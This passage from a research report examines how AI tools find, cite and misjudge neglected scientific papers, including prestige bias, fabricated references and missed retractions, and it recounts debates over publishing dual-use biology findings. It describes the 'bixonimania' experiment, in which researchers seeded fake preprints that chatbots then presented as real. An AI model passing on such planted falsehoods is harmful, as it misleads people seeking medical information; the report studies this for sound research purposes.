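Here p_i is the vector for paper i, c is the average of all n vectors, and KE, the "knowledge extent", is the distance from c to the furthest paper. For example, if each vector had one number instead of 768, papers at 0, 2 and 10 would have their centre at 4 and a KE of 6. The median KE was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that did not. Fewer than 1% of the papers used AI, so this does not mean that science as a whole shrank by that much.

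The measure concerns the topics scientists work on, not the papers they read. A geologist who uses a neural network to classify satellite images counts as an AI user, even if she found her references without AI. Most of the AI in the study was much older than chatbots. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which Pearson published in 1901. The results for the period since language models became common look similar, but Hao and colleagues call that analysis preliminary.

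They found that the availability of data explained the concentration better than a topic's popularity or funding did. AI methods need plenty of data, so scientists who use them choose subjects that have it. This could still cause neglect, because fields with little data will have fewer scientists who might need their findings. But the scientists who use AI could still be reading more widely.

### Why the results differ

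Tests in which models give references from memory still conflict with records of what people read and cite, partly because the models in those tests could not search. A search engine can return a paper with two citations as easily as one with 2,000 if the text matches the question, but a model's recall of papers gets much worse as their citation counts fall.

Search does not remove the bias completely, because the model still has to choose among the results. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 computer science research questions, each with ten candidate papers. The models had to choose the paper that best answered each question, based on its title, abstract, venue, citation count and author details. The researchers then swapped the details about reputation between prestigious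 and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged.

The swap changed 39.2% of the choices overall and 22–27% for the three strongest models. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on another try, so the pattern of choices is more informative. The most prestigious papers made up 30% of the candidates and received 52.1% of the choices with their real details, but only 32.5% after the swap. The least prestigious papers made up 20% of the candidates, and their share of the choices rose from 11.8% to 20.2%. Reputation clearly mattered, but if it had been the only factor, the obscure papers would have gained much more from the prestigious details they were given.

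Telling the models very firmly to ignore prestige reduced the share of choices that changed, from 44.2% to 31.4%. A milder instruction slightly increased that share in the three strongest models and made the models mention prestige much less, so their stated reasons are a poor guide to whether prestige affected a choice.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a related preference: chat systems that search the web favour better-known websites among the search results, although at most about 5% of the web addresses they cite come from the model's memory. This preference need not harm obscure papers, since arXiv is well known and hosts many papers that hardly anyone cites. It is probably more harmful to a thesis on a small university's server.

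The type of question may matter too. Many papers would be reasonable answers to a request for good references on earthquake-resistant buildings, and fame is an easy way to choose among them. Fame is less useful for a precise question, which may have only one right answer. The searches for solutions to Erdős problems involved precise questions, and GPT-5 found a remark in a 1961 paper that even the paper's reviewer had missed.

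Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inspire*, offer some support for this. They gave research agents 476 computer science problems with the solutions removed and asked them to find earlier papers that would help. The agents were better at finding a single isolated paper than at assembling a broad set. But precision cannot fully explain the difference, because the models in the missing-citation test still favoured famous works even when filling one particular gap. To separate the effects, researchers could ask the same model a broad and a narrow version of each question, with and without search, and compare the citation counts of the papers it names. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with search, but only for tone.

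The papers in the reading study may have had fewer citations simply because they were newer. A paper that receives ten citations a year has 80 after eight years, but only about 76 if it is 0.379 years younger. That difference of almost 5% is about twice the 2.34% drop that Kusumegi and colleagues found. They describe their measure as the average log of the cited works' citation counts and don't mention adjusting for age. If they made no adjustment, age could explain the whole drop, and researchers who used AI may not have moved towards less famous work.

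Age is a much weaker explanation for the models' preference for famous papers. The models chose older works than the human authors did, and older works have had more time to collect citations. But the age gap was largest for critical citations, where the models chose works 1.6 to 3.3 years older and the gap in fame was smallest. For these citations, two of the six models chose less-cited works than the humans did.

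The findings therefore conflict less than they first seem to. Models favour famous papers when they answer from memory, and probably to a lesser degree when they choose among search results. The evidence that AI leads people to less famous papers is weak after accounting for the papers' age. The increase in visits to books is more convincing, because newness doesn't explain it and a book can contain many results that its title doesn't mention.

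### Tests on rarely cited papers

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tested whether models with web search can give correct reference details for rarely cited papers. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for full reference details, such as the journal, year and page numbers. In the table, the citation counts are ranges across four fields, and the last column shows ranges across the three models.

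| Papers | Median citations | Details correct | References with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 500–3,567 | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 0–7 | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 0–22 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

The models did worse on rarely cited papers, but the gap was smaller than expected from tests of their memory. GPT-5 consulted a median of at least 64 sources for rarely cited papers and for recent ones, compared with 30 for popular ones, so search partly made up for weaker recall. The newest papers were the hardest, probably because search engines had not yet indexed them well.

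This test involved looking up papers the user could already name, but someone looking for a neglected finding usually doesn't know the title. The papers came from 40 leading journals and conferences, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so they were much easier to find than a thesis or a report in a local journal.

Agents score much lower when they have to find papers themselves. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven research agents found 21% of the papers that experts had cited in reviews of a subject. Newer agents reached 25%, mainly by listing more papers. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), search systems missed most of the papers that had inspired a research project. Agents that searched repeatedly did no better than a single search by meaning. However, these agents used older models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and more capable models scored higher.

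*SciNet* (2026) tested how well systems could find the most novel papers on a subject and the most disruptive, meaning those that changed the direction of later research. The best systems found 1.47% of the novel papers and 4.71% of the disruptive ones in their first 50 results. A novel paper is not necessarily a neglected one, though, and recognising novelty requires judging the whole field as well as searching effectively.

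None of these tests measures how often current research agents find useful papers that almost nobody cites. Tests built on published references are badly suited to measuring this because they count a relevant paper that the experts overlooked as a mistake. A better test would start with rarely cited papers, have specialists write questions that each paper answers, and check whether an agent finds the paper without being given its title.

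### Old papers and new citations

Even if AI leads readers to newer papers, that does not help them find old, forgotten ones. A preprint from last month may have no citations only because it is new. ArXiv opened in 1991, so its reading data offer little evidence of whether anyone is rediscovering papers from the 1960s. Everything on arXiv is free and digital, so the data also cannot show whether AI users miss work behind paywalls. AI tools cannot search or train on text that exists only on paper.

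These biases could grow as more people rely on AI tools. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) argues that researchers may be more likely to cite papers that appear in AI-written reports. The Spanish plume study similarly predicts that papers the tools can open may gain citations over those they cannot. Later models would then be trained on text containing those citations, which would make the same papers easier for them to recall.

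In the Spanish plume test, the tool that cited the most articles included all 18 that discussed the subject in depth, but only because it cited nearly everything, so its users would still have had to work out which 18 to read.

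## How far can a neglected finding be trusted?

Readers have less evidence for judging a neglected paper than a famous one, because other researchers may never have repeated the experiment or checked the result for mistakes. If an AI system reports the finding, it may actually be a retracted claim, a hoax or a scanning error.

### Is neglect a sign of error?

A finding may have been neglected because it is wrong. Researchers who try to build on a result and fail often don't publish the failure. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues in which strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, which show no effect. Several laboratories may therefore have tried and failed to build on a paper that seems to have been ignored. Specialists may also have seen an obvious flaw and not thought it worth a reply.

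Some neglected papers are fakes. Paper mills are businesses that sell mass-produced, low-quality papers, often with invented data. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) gathered 32,786 suspected examples. They calculate that the number of suspected paper-mill articles doubles every 1.5 years, while the total number of papers doubles every 15 years. They acknowledge that part of this growth may come from people looking harder for fakes. Most fakes probably remain undetected. Zimmer (2025) reported in The New York Times that the researchers think the true number may be 100 times the number they identified.

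The problem is much worse in some subjects than in others. Journals have retracted about 0.1% of papers on CRISPR-Cas9 gene editing. For papers on cancer and microRNAs, which are short molecules that regulate genes, the rate peaked at about 4%. Closer scrutiny of microRNA papers could explain some of the difference. But Richardson and colleagues found similar rates of ordinary corrections in all the subfields they compared, which suggests that scrutiny did not differ much.

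On the other hand, many findings are neglected for reasons that have little to do with quality. Publishing a measurement in Portuguese doesn't make it less accurate, and neither does describing it in different terms from the people who needed it.

Widely cited papers can be unreliable too. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) examined 80 papers from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Other researchers had tried to replicate each one by testing its claims again with new data. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap remained after the failures became public, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers accept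 weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they say their data cannot show what caused the gap.

The study shows that a high citation count is poor evidence that a result is right. This doesn't mean that neglected papers are more reliable than famous ones, because all 80 papers came from prominent journals, so the study compared well-known papers with even better-known ones.

Many published findings have failed to replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to replicate 164 papers from 54 journals. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same direction, 49.3% succeeded. Other definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The median effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.10 in the new studies and 0.25 in the originals. Zimmer (2026) reports that researchers in earlier projects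 matched the original results for 39% of 100 psychology papers and for fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original was wrong, since the second study may have missed a real effect or differed in some way that mattered.

There seems to be no comparable figure for neglected papers, so the best guide to whether one can be trusted is why people missed it. A sound-looking thesis that sat unread in a library deserves about as much trust as any other thesis from the same field and period. Richardson and colleagues also found an article about roasting hazelnuts in a journal about HIV/AIDS care, which deserves much more suspicion.

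### A worked example

Even a good filter can leave a list of mostly false findings if few of the candidates were true. This is a particular problem for AI searches, because the number of possible links between published results is enormous.

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate findings, such as possible new uses for drugs, and 1% of them are true. A filter, perhaps a language model that reads the relevant papers, keeps 80% of the true candidates and removes 95% of the false ones. That leaves 80 of the 100 true candidates and 495 of the 9,900 false ones, so only about 14% of the remaining candidates are true.

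In general, if a share p of the candidates is true, and the filter keeps a share s of the true ones and f of the false ones, the share of survivors that are true is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s + (1-p)\,f}.$$

A second check with the same error rates changes the result a great deal, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first filter's.

| Stage | True candidates left | False candidates left | Share true |
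|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| After one check | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| After two checks | 64 | 25 | 72% |
| After three checks | 51 | 1 | 98% |

The price is that three checks also discard about half of the true findings.

When a second language model checks the first, its independence matters as much as its accuracy. Two models trained on similar text may misread the same paper in the same way. If half of the false candidates that pass the first model also pass the second, about 248 of them remain with the 64 true ones, and the share of true findings rises only from 14% to 21%. Google DeepMind's Aletheia checked its own answers to the Erdős problems, and most of the answers it passed were wrong.

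The share of candidates that are true before filtering also matters. If half are true, one pass through the same filter gives a list that is 94% true. Half is a reasonable guess for results measured and reported in well-known social science journals, where roughly half of papers replicate. A connection that a program has put together from two papers is usually much less likely to be true before filtering, so it needs more checking, even when both papers are respectable.

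As in the example, researchers often design an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. A single positive result for an unlikely hypothesis is therefore still more likely to be wrong than right. Chauhan cites a well-known 2005 paper by John Ioannidis that used similar reasoning to argue that many published findings are false.

### Scanning errors

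Some of the false material in AI answers comes from old papers that were sound. "Vegetative electron microscopy", for example, is a laboratory method that does not exist. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems have preserved and reinforced. Gizmodo reports that they traced it to two papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. The software that digitised the papers seems to have read straight across the columns of text, joining words from unrelated sentences.

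The phrase has since appeared in nearly two dozen new papers, according to a February 2025 count in Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*. Scientific fraud investigators treat it as a possible sign of a paper mill, but the publisher Elsevier said it was "content" with the wording in a 2024 paper whose senior author was an Elsevier editor.

Such an error is hard to remove from a model. Snoswell and colleagues point out that deleting every text that contains the phrase would also delete articles explaining that it is nonsense. Many developers won't say exactly what is in their training data, so outsiders cannot easily look for other errors like it.

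Digitising old papers makes many neglected findings searchable, but it can also introduce errors. Readers can spot a nonsense phrase fairly easily if they look, but a misplaced decimal point in a scanned table could look normal. Anyone who plans to rely on a number from an old paper should check it against an image of the page.

### Retracted papers

A journal may retract, or withdraw, a paper, usually because of serious error or misconduct. The text often stays online, and a model may have learned its claims without connecting them to the retraction.

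In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 articles that were retracted or otherwise in doubt, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned the retractions or other concerns.

The model may have been able to identify the retractions but not mentioned them unprompted. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested this by asking three models directly. The models ran offline and saw only each article's title and abstract. They wrongly classified 82% to 88% of 161 retracted articles as not retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they usually gave the wrong reason for it. The retracted articles had received a lot of attention online, so the models would probably do even worse on obscure ones.

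Tools designed for research have also had trouble identifying retracted papers. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary, then whether the paper had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, getting all five answers right for eight papers. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not do so for any paper. SciSpace included the retracted paper in its overview without a warning for eight of the 15. These versions are more than a year old and newer ones may well do better, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a research tool checks for retractions.

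### The invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would repeat it. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that her team thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the papers and stated outright that the papers were made up.

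In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of the questions they were answering described the symptoms without naming the disease. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the chatbots suggested bixonimania only after ruling out more common causes.

The bixonimania experiment was designed to show how material gets into training data, but the dates suggest that the chatbots' earliest answers came from web searches. According to its withdrawal record, one of the preprints, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), *Bixonimania*, went online on 6 May 2024, after Copilot and Gemini had already described the disease. They must have relied on the blog posts or the other preprint. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so this material was probably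 too recent to be in the training data.

The preprints also fooled people. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited them as real sources in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. That gave chatbots a more respectable source for the disease. The newsletter aicentral says that *Cureus* retracted the paper only after *Nature* asked about it. The newsletter also corrects a viral claim that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

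The preprint stayed up until April 2026. Around that time, ChatGPT told *Nature* that bixonimania was probably made up, but a few days later it said the disease was real, according to Futurism.

The hoax was easier because bixonimania was an obscure subject. The two fake papers were half of everything written about it, whereas two fake papers about asthma would have little effect because thousands of real ones would contradict them. A search that is good at finding the only paper on a topic will find it even if it is fake, and the reader will have no other papers on the topic to check it against.

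### Which checks work?

The easiest check is to look a paper up in a database of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's. Asking a chatbot is a poor substitute. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has a very large number of retractions. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of these. They also wrongly labelled as retracted almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of papers by other people.

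Those false alarms would far outnumber the correct warnings in ordinary use. If 10 of 10,000 references were retracted, a chatbot with these error rates would flag at most five of the 10, along with about 450 sound papers, so about 99% of its warnings would be wrong. The offline models that Thelwall tested wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of sound papers, but missed most of the retracted ones.

A clean record in the database is only mildly reassuring. Richardson and colleagues examined 2,213 articles that readers had flagged because their images also appeared in other articles. Such duplication implies that the studies did not happen as described, yet journals had retracted only 34.1% of the articles. So it also helps to check PubPeer, a website where readers report problems with published papers.

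Asking a model to look for mistakes in the paper itself may not help much. Thelwall asked the same three models to report only clear errors of method, and all three flagged errors in most of the articles they assessed, too often to separate good papers from bad. A check of some of the flagged errors, covering 30 articles, found two that were plausible and others that were wrong or trivial. The models were fairly small, so stronger ones may do better.

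Tracing a claim back to its original data is more useful. The reader follows the citations to the paper that first reported the result and checks what the researchers measured, in whom, and how large the effect was. This would have exposed bixonimania in a minute or two. If the data are available, someone can also rerun the analysis. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that data were available for only 24% of 600 papers in the social and behavioural sciences. Researchers got at least approximately the same result for 91% of papers when they had both the data and the code, but for only 38% when they had to rebuild the data from public sources. For a neglected paper from the 1960s, the data may no longer exist.

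Repeating an analysis can catch a mistake in the calculations, but not a badly chosen method. In another part of the project, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. About 74% of these analyses led to the original conclusion, and 24% found no effect or were inconclusive.

A contradiction search looks for evidence against the finding. It needs to be separate because, as Chauhan explains, a question worded like the hypothesis tends to bring up papers that support it, while reports of failed experiments often use different language. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for a while. An AI system that read only the early papers would find many positive experiments and might recommend more research. A search for failed replications would turn up a large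 2016 study in which many laboratories followed a plan registered in advance and found little support for the effect.

Nobody seems to have measured how reliably current AI tools find such contradictions. Language models also tend to cite less critically than people do, so users should explicitly ask for failed replications and null results. Even a perfect search would miss unpublished failures.

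Expert judgment is better tested. In the same project as the reanalyses, people predicted whether findings would replicate, and their forecasts, collected by two methods, were right 76% and 78% of the time. None of three automated methods was consistently effective. The project began in 2019, so its results are little evidence of how well the latest language models would do.

These forecasts are useful for published findings, about half of which replicate, but much less useful for findings that are unlikely to be true. If an expert correctly judges 77% of true findings and 77% of false ones, the expert's approval raises the probability that a finding is true from 50% to 77%. For a finding with a 1% chance of being true, approval raises the probability to only about 3%.

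For most findings outside mathematics, the best check is a new experiment, because a model's misreading of an old paper has no effect on the result. Testing 10,000 candidates is too expensive, but testing the 575 that pass the first filter in the worked example may be practical. If the experiments have the usual error rates, 72% of the candidates with a positive result would be true, and a second positive result from another laboratory would raise that to 98%.

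## What did biology and chemistry learn from publishing hazardous findings?

A reliable finding can still do harm. Dual-use research is done for good ends, but someone could also use its results to cause serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus spreads may help health agencies prepare for an outbreak and also help someone start one.

Scientists, editors and governments have argued in public about hazardous findings for more than twenty years. They have tried publishing in full, leaving out details, and keeping results private. Nearly all the arguments were about new manuscripts, so they offer only indirect guidance on old papers that AI tools make easier to search.

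### How journals began to review papers for security

In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to US senators and journalists, killing five people. The attacks caused a crisis for science, according to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism* in Issues in Science and Technology, because officials said the attacker was most likely a microbiologist in the United States. The FBI eventually named a biodefence researcher at a US Army laboratory, who died before trial, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* (Resnik, 2024). If the FBI was right, stricter journals would not have prevented the attack. But critics said that several papers from the early 2000s could help terrorists.

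The American Society for Microbiology, which published 11 journals, asked the National Academy of Sciences to hold a meeting because the society was worried that technical articles might inadvertently help terrorists. Its president, Ronald Atlas, gave this reason in remarks published by CSIS, a Washington think tank that took part.

After the meeting, a group of editors and authors issued the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). They promised to keep publishing papers in enough detail for others to reproduce the work, partly because biodefence research also depends on reliable results. They accepted that editors may occasionally judge a paper's likely harm to outweigh its benefits, and should then ask for changes or reject it. They did not explain how to weigh harm against benefit.

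Editors seem to have used this power rarely. Zientzia.eus' *Terrorist obsession* reports an early count from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which had apparently flagged 20 articles on security grounds and published all of them unchanged. Twenty articles are enough to rule out frequent refusals but too few to rule out occasional ones, since a journal that refused one flagged paper in seven would still have about a 5% chance of accepting 20 in a row. The count also leaves out papers that worried authors never submitted.

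Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use* that most, if not all, papers describing worrying dual-use research had appeared in full. They knew of no life science journal that had removed details for security reasons before 2013.

The US National Research Council's 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, recommended that reviewers raise concerns when a scientist proposes an experiment, instead of waiting for the results. It identified types of experiment that deserve special attention, such as those that would make a disease spread more easily or a vaccine work less well. It also recommended an expert body to advise scientists, editors and officials. The government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) the same year, but gave it no power to stop a journal from publishing.

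### The milk-supply paper

Before the board's first meeting, officials clashed with the journal PNAS over a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University, which modelled what might happen if terrorists poisoned the US milk supply. PNAS planned to publish the paper on 25 May 2005, but postponed it after Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, objected. Health officials thought it amounted to a blueprint for terrorists, according to *Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005).

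The objection came late. Wein told CBS News that another health official had already asked to see the paper. Wein said he sent it and, when he heard nothing back, assumed there was no problem.

After meeting with officials, the Academy published the paper in late June without substantive changes. Its president, Bruce Alberts, argued in an editorial that open analysis of terrorism can make a country safer. He and the researchers pointed out that much of the information was already on the internet. Wein said that publication helps the public put pressure on slow policymakers. He complained that neither the food industry nor the government had visibly begun to take deliberate attacks seriously.

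The health department still thought publication was wrong. Its spokesman, Marc Wolfson, objected to the information "being packaged the way it was", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. His objection applies even if every fact in the paper was already public.

The delay was useful in one respect, because the Academy learned during the discussions that milk processing had improved since 2001, so the country may have been safer than the paper estimated. But the dispute exposed a weakness in the 2003 statement. PNAS had given the paper a special security review, as promised, and the government still thought the result was dangerous. Elisa Harris, an analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that journals and scientists needed real guidelines for assessing such risks.

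Nobody is known to have carried out an attack like the one in the paper. That is only weak evidence that publishing the paper was safe, since such attacks were also extremely rare before 2005.

### The bird flu papers

NSABB faced a harder case in 2011, when it reviewed two papers on how H5N1 bird flu might become able to spread between mammals. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. In December, the board recommended that both journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work, because it feared those details could help someone cause a pandemic.

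The journals agreed in principle, but only if the US government found a way to share the missing details, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The condition was reasonable, because laboratories that monitor bird flu might have needed those details. But officials would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could receive the details, and how to stop them from passing the details on. They had no system for this ready when the board met again.

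In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva favoured publishing both papers in full. Paul Keim, who chaired NSABB, was reportedly disappointed. At the end of March, however, the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation. Board members voted unanimously to recommend full publication of Kawaoka's paper, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* (2012). The vote on Fouchier's was 12 to 6 in favour.

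NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the board's reasons. Members no longer thought the papers would immediately enable misuse, and new evidence suggested that the details could help countries watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. The government had also just introduced new rules for reviewing such research. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reports that these rules influenced Keim, who told journalists that his concern had always been what experiments would come next.

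The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both projects. In the *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012), the agency's director announced that the government agreed with the board. Both papers appeared in full within about two months.

The board's first recommendation may have been right despite this reversal. By March the manuscripts had changed, there was new evidence about their benefits, and the plan for sharing the details privately had failed. In December the board had compared full publication with redaction that gave the right scientists access to the details, but by March the realistic alternative to full publication was redaction that might withhold them from everyone.

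### The withheld toxin sequence

The next well-known case came in October 2013, when Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health reported what it believed was the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years, and one that no available treatment could neutralise. The team itself asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to publish the report without the toxin's genetic sequence, in case somebody used it to make a weapon. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the editors agreed and waived their usual rule that authors make such sequences public.

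Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, explained that federal officials had neither recommended withholding the sequence nor placed any conditions on publication. Readers could easily have concluded that the government wanted the sequence kept secret, because the journal had mentioned in an editorial that Arnon consulted experts at several federal agencies.

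The toxin later turned out to be less dangerous than the team had thought. CIDRAP reports that scientists from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin published a study of it in the same journal in 2015. They found that an existing antitoxin could neutralise it, which removed the main reason for secrecy.

Withholding the sequence probably made this mistake harder to correct. Other laboratories needed the sequence or a sample to study the toxin properly, and they depended on the team whose claim they wanted to check for both. This is a general problem with redaction, because the more alarming a claim is, the stronger the case for hiding its details and the more important it is for others to check it.

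Still, Arnon's team had a sensible reason to withhold the sequence, given what it believed. If no antitoxin had worked, a delay could have given researchers time to develop one. A delay with a clear purpose and end is easier to justify than permanent secrecy, although someone still has to decide when the danger has passed.

### Describing a risk without the results

In 2022, researchers from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals and their co-authors published a warning but withheld the results behind it. The small US company uses AI to look for medicines. Before a Swiss conference on weapons risks from new biology and chemistry, its researchers considered whether someone could misuse such systems to design chemical weapons. In a computer test, the system proposed many molecules that it predicted would be toxic.

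They then stopped the test and kept the results "under lock and key", according to *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*. They presented the risk at the conference and published a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* quotes Fabio Urbina, one of the company's scientists, as saying that the experience "just felt a little surreal".

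No board or government agency made this decision for them. They argued for publishing because other companies using similar systems had not thought enough about misuse. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), published by co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, King's College London, calls the paper a "wake-up call". The paper attracted wide press coverage, and a later editorial discussed how to keep science open while preventing misuse.

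The compromise suited this case better than it would have suited bird flu, because a drug company can tighten its security without seeing the list of molecules, whereas a laboratory that monitors viruses may need to know exactly which changes to look for. But outsiders had to take the seriousness of the risk partly on trust. Nobody had made the predicted molecules to see whether the system was right. A malicious reader can also learn where to look from a public warning, a risk called an attention hazard.

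### Can a collection of public facts be dangerous?

Wolfson's complaint about how the milk paper "packaged" its information had a precedent in nuclear weapons. In 1979, the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing an article by the journalist Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no access to classified information and said he had relied on public documents and interviews. The government replied that the law on nuclear secrets still applied, and that the danger came from presenting certain ideas together for the first time.

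Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article in March. He accepted that it was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster. He also believed that some of its central ideas were not public, so his ruling did not depend only on the danger of combining known facts.

The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found a sensitive weapons report on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos because officials had declassified it by mistake. In September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information as the banned article, written by a computer programmer who studied the subject as a hobby. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in November. No appeal court decided whether the government can ban the publication of a collection of public facts.

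Swanson's work on fish oil shows that the government's argument could be right in principle, since a harmful conclusion could be hidden in public papers just as the link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was. Alberts and Wein's reply that much of the information is already available is therefore not enough, because the pieces may be easy to get even if no one has put them together.

A good compilation also saves an attacker work, because its author has already found the relevant papers, discarded the wrong ones and worked out how the rest fit together. Publishing it adds a lot of danger if that work was the hardest part of causing harm, but little if the attacker would still face much harder practical problems. Officials and editors therefore have to compare the work it saves with everything else an attacker would need, and knowing which facts are already public isn't enough for that.

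The *Progressive* case also shows the limits of suppressing a compilation. If one outsider can compile the information, another probably can too, and a court case gives people a reason to try. A ban may still delay them, but the delay is less useful if software can repeat the compilation quickly.

### US rules up to late 2026

The US government has traditionally restricted the results of basic research mainly by classifying those that needed protection, according to *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2006). *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2013) notes that the government otherwise generally supports publishing the research it funds, since wide access can lead to new inventions and economic growth.

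Since the bird flu dispute, officials have relied more on conditions attached to research grants. The 2012 rules let agencies ask for changes to a risky project, request voluntary redaction, or withdraw funding. Further policies followed in 2014 and 2017. In May 2024, the White House extended special reviews to a wider range of studies, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

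The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced all of these in July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. An independent body must review research that might fall into this category before an agency can fund it.

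The new policy has much less to do with publication. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for potentially dangerous research, and editors "could consider" stricter checks than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks, authors must use their cover letter to describe the precautions they took. A funded project may also need a plan for controlling information, which can include telling a journal about the research before submitting a manuscript. The policy doesn't require journals to reject any paper, and many leading journals are based outside the United States.

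The policy's definition of serious harm to society includes information hazards, and researchers must consider "informational" risks when they assess a proposal. But the policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country or organisation on a restricted list. The ban would therefore probably not cover an AI search that combined hazardous findings from old papers. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments in biology and AI.

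The policy's effect depends largely on how agencies apply it. They had 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to publish guidance for research institutions, and CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also put the start in mid-November. No agency seems to have published its guidance by early December. An earlier suspension of federal funding for this kind of research remains until the guidance and the new review system are ready.

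Some scientists think the policy goes too far. ASM (2026) supports strong oversight but warns that the policy's broad categories could stop research needed to respond to future outbreaks. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford who has called for tighter controls, said the ways of applying the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought its purpose was to discourage infectious disease research generally.

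### Rules in other countries

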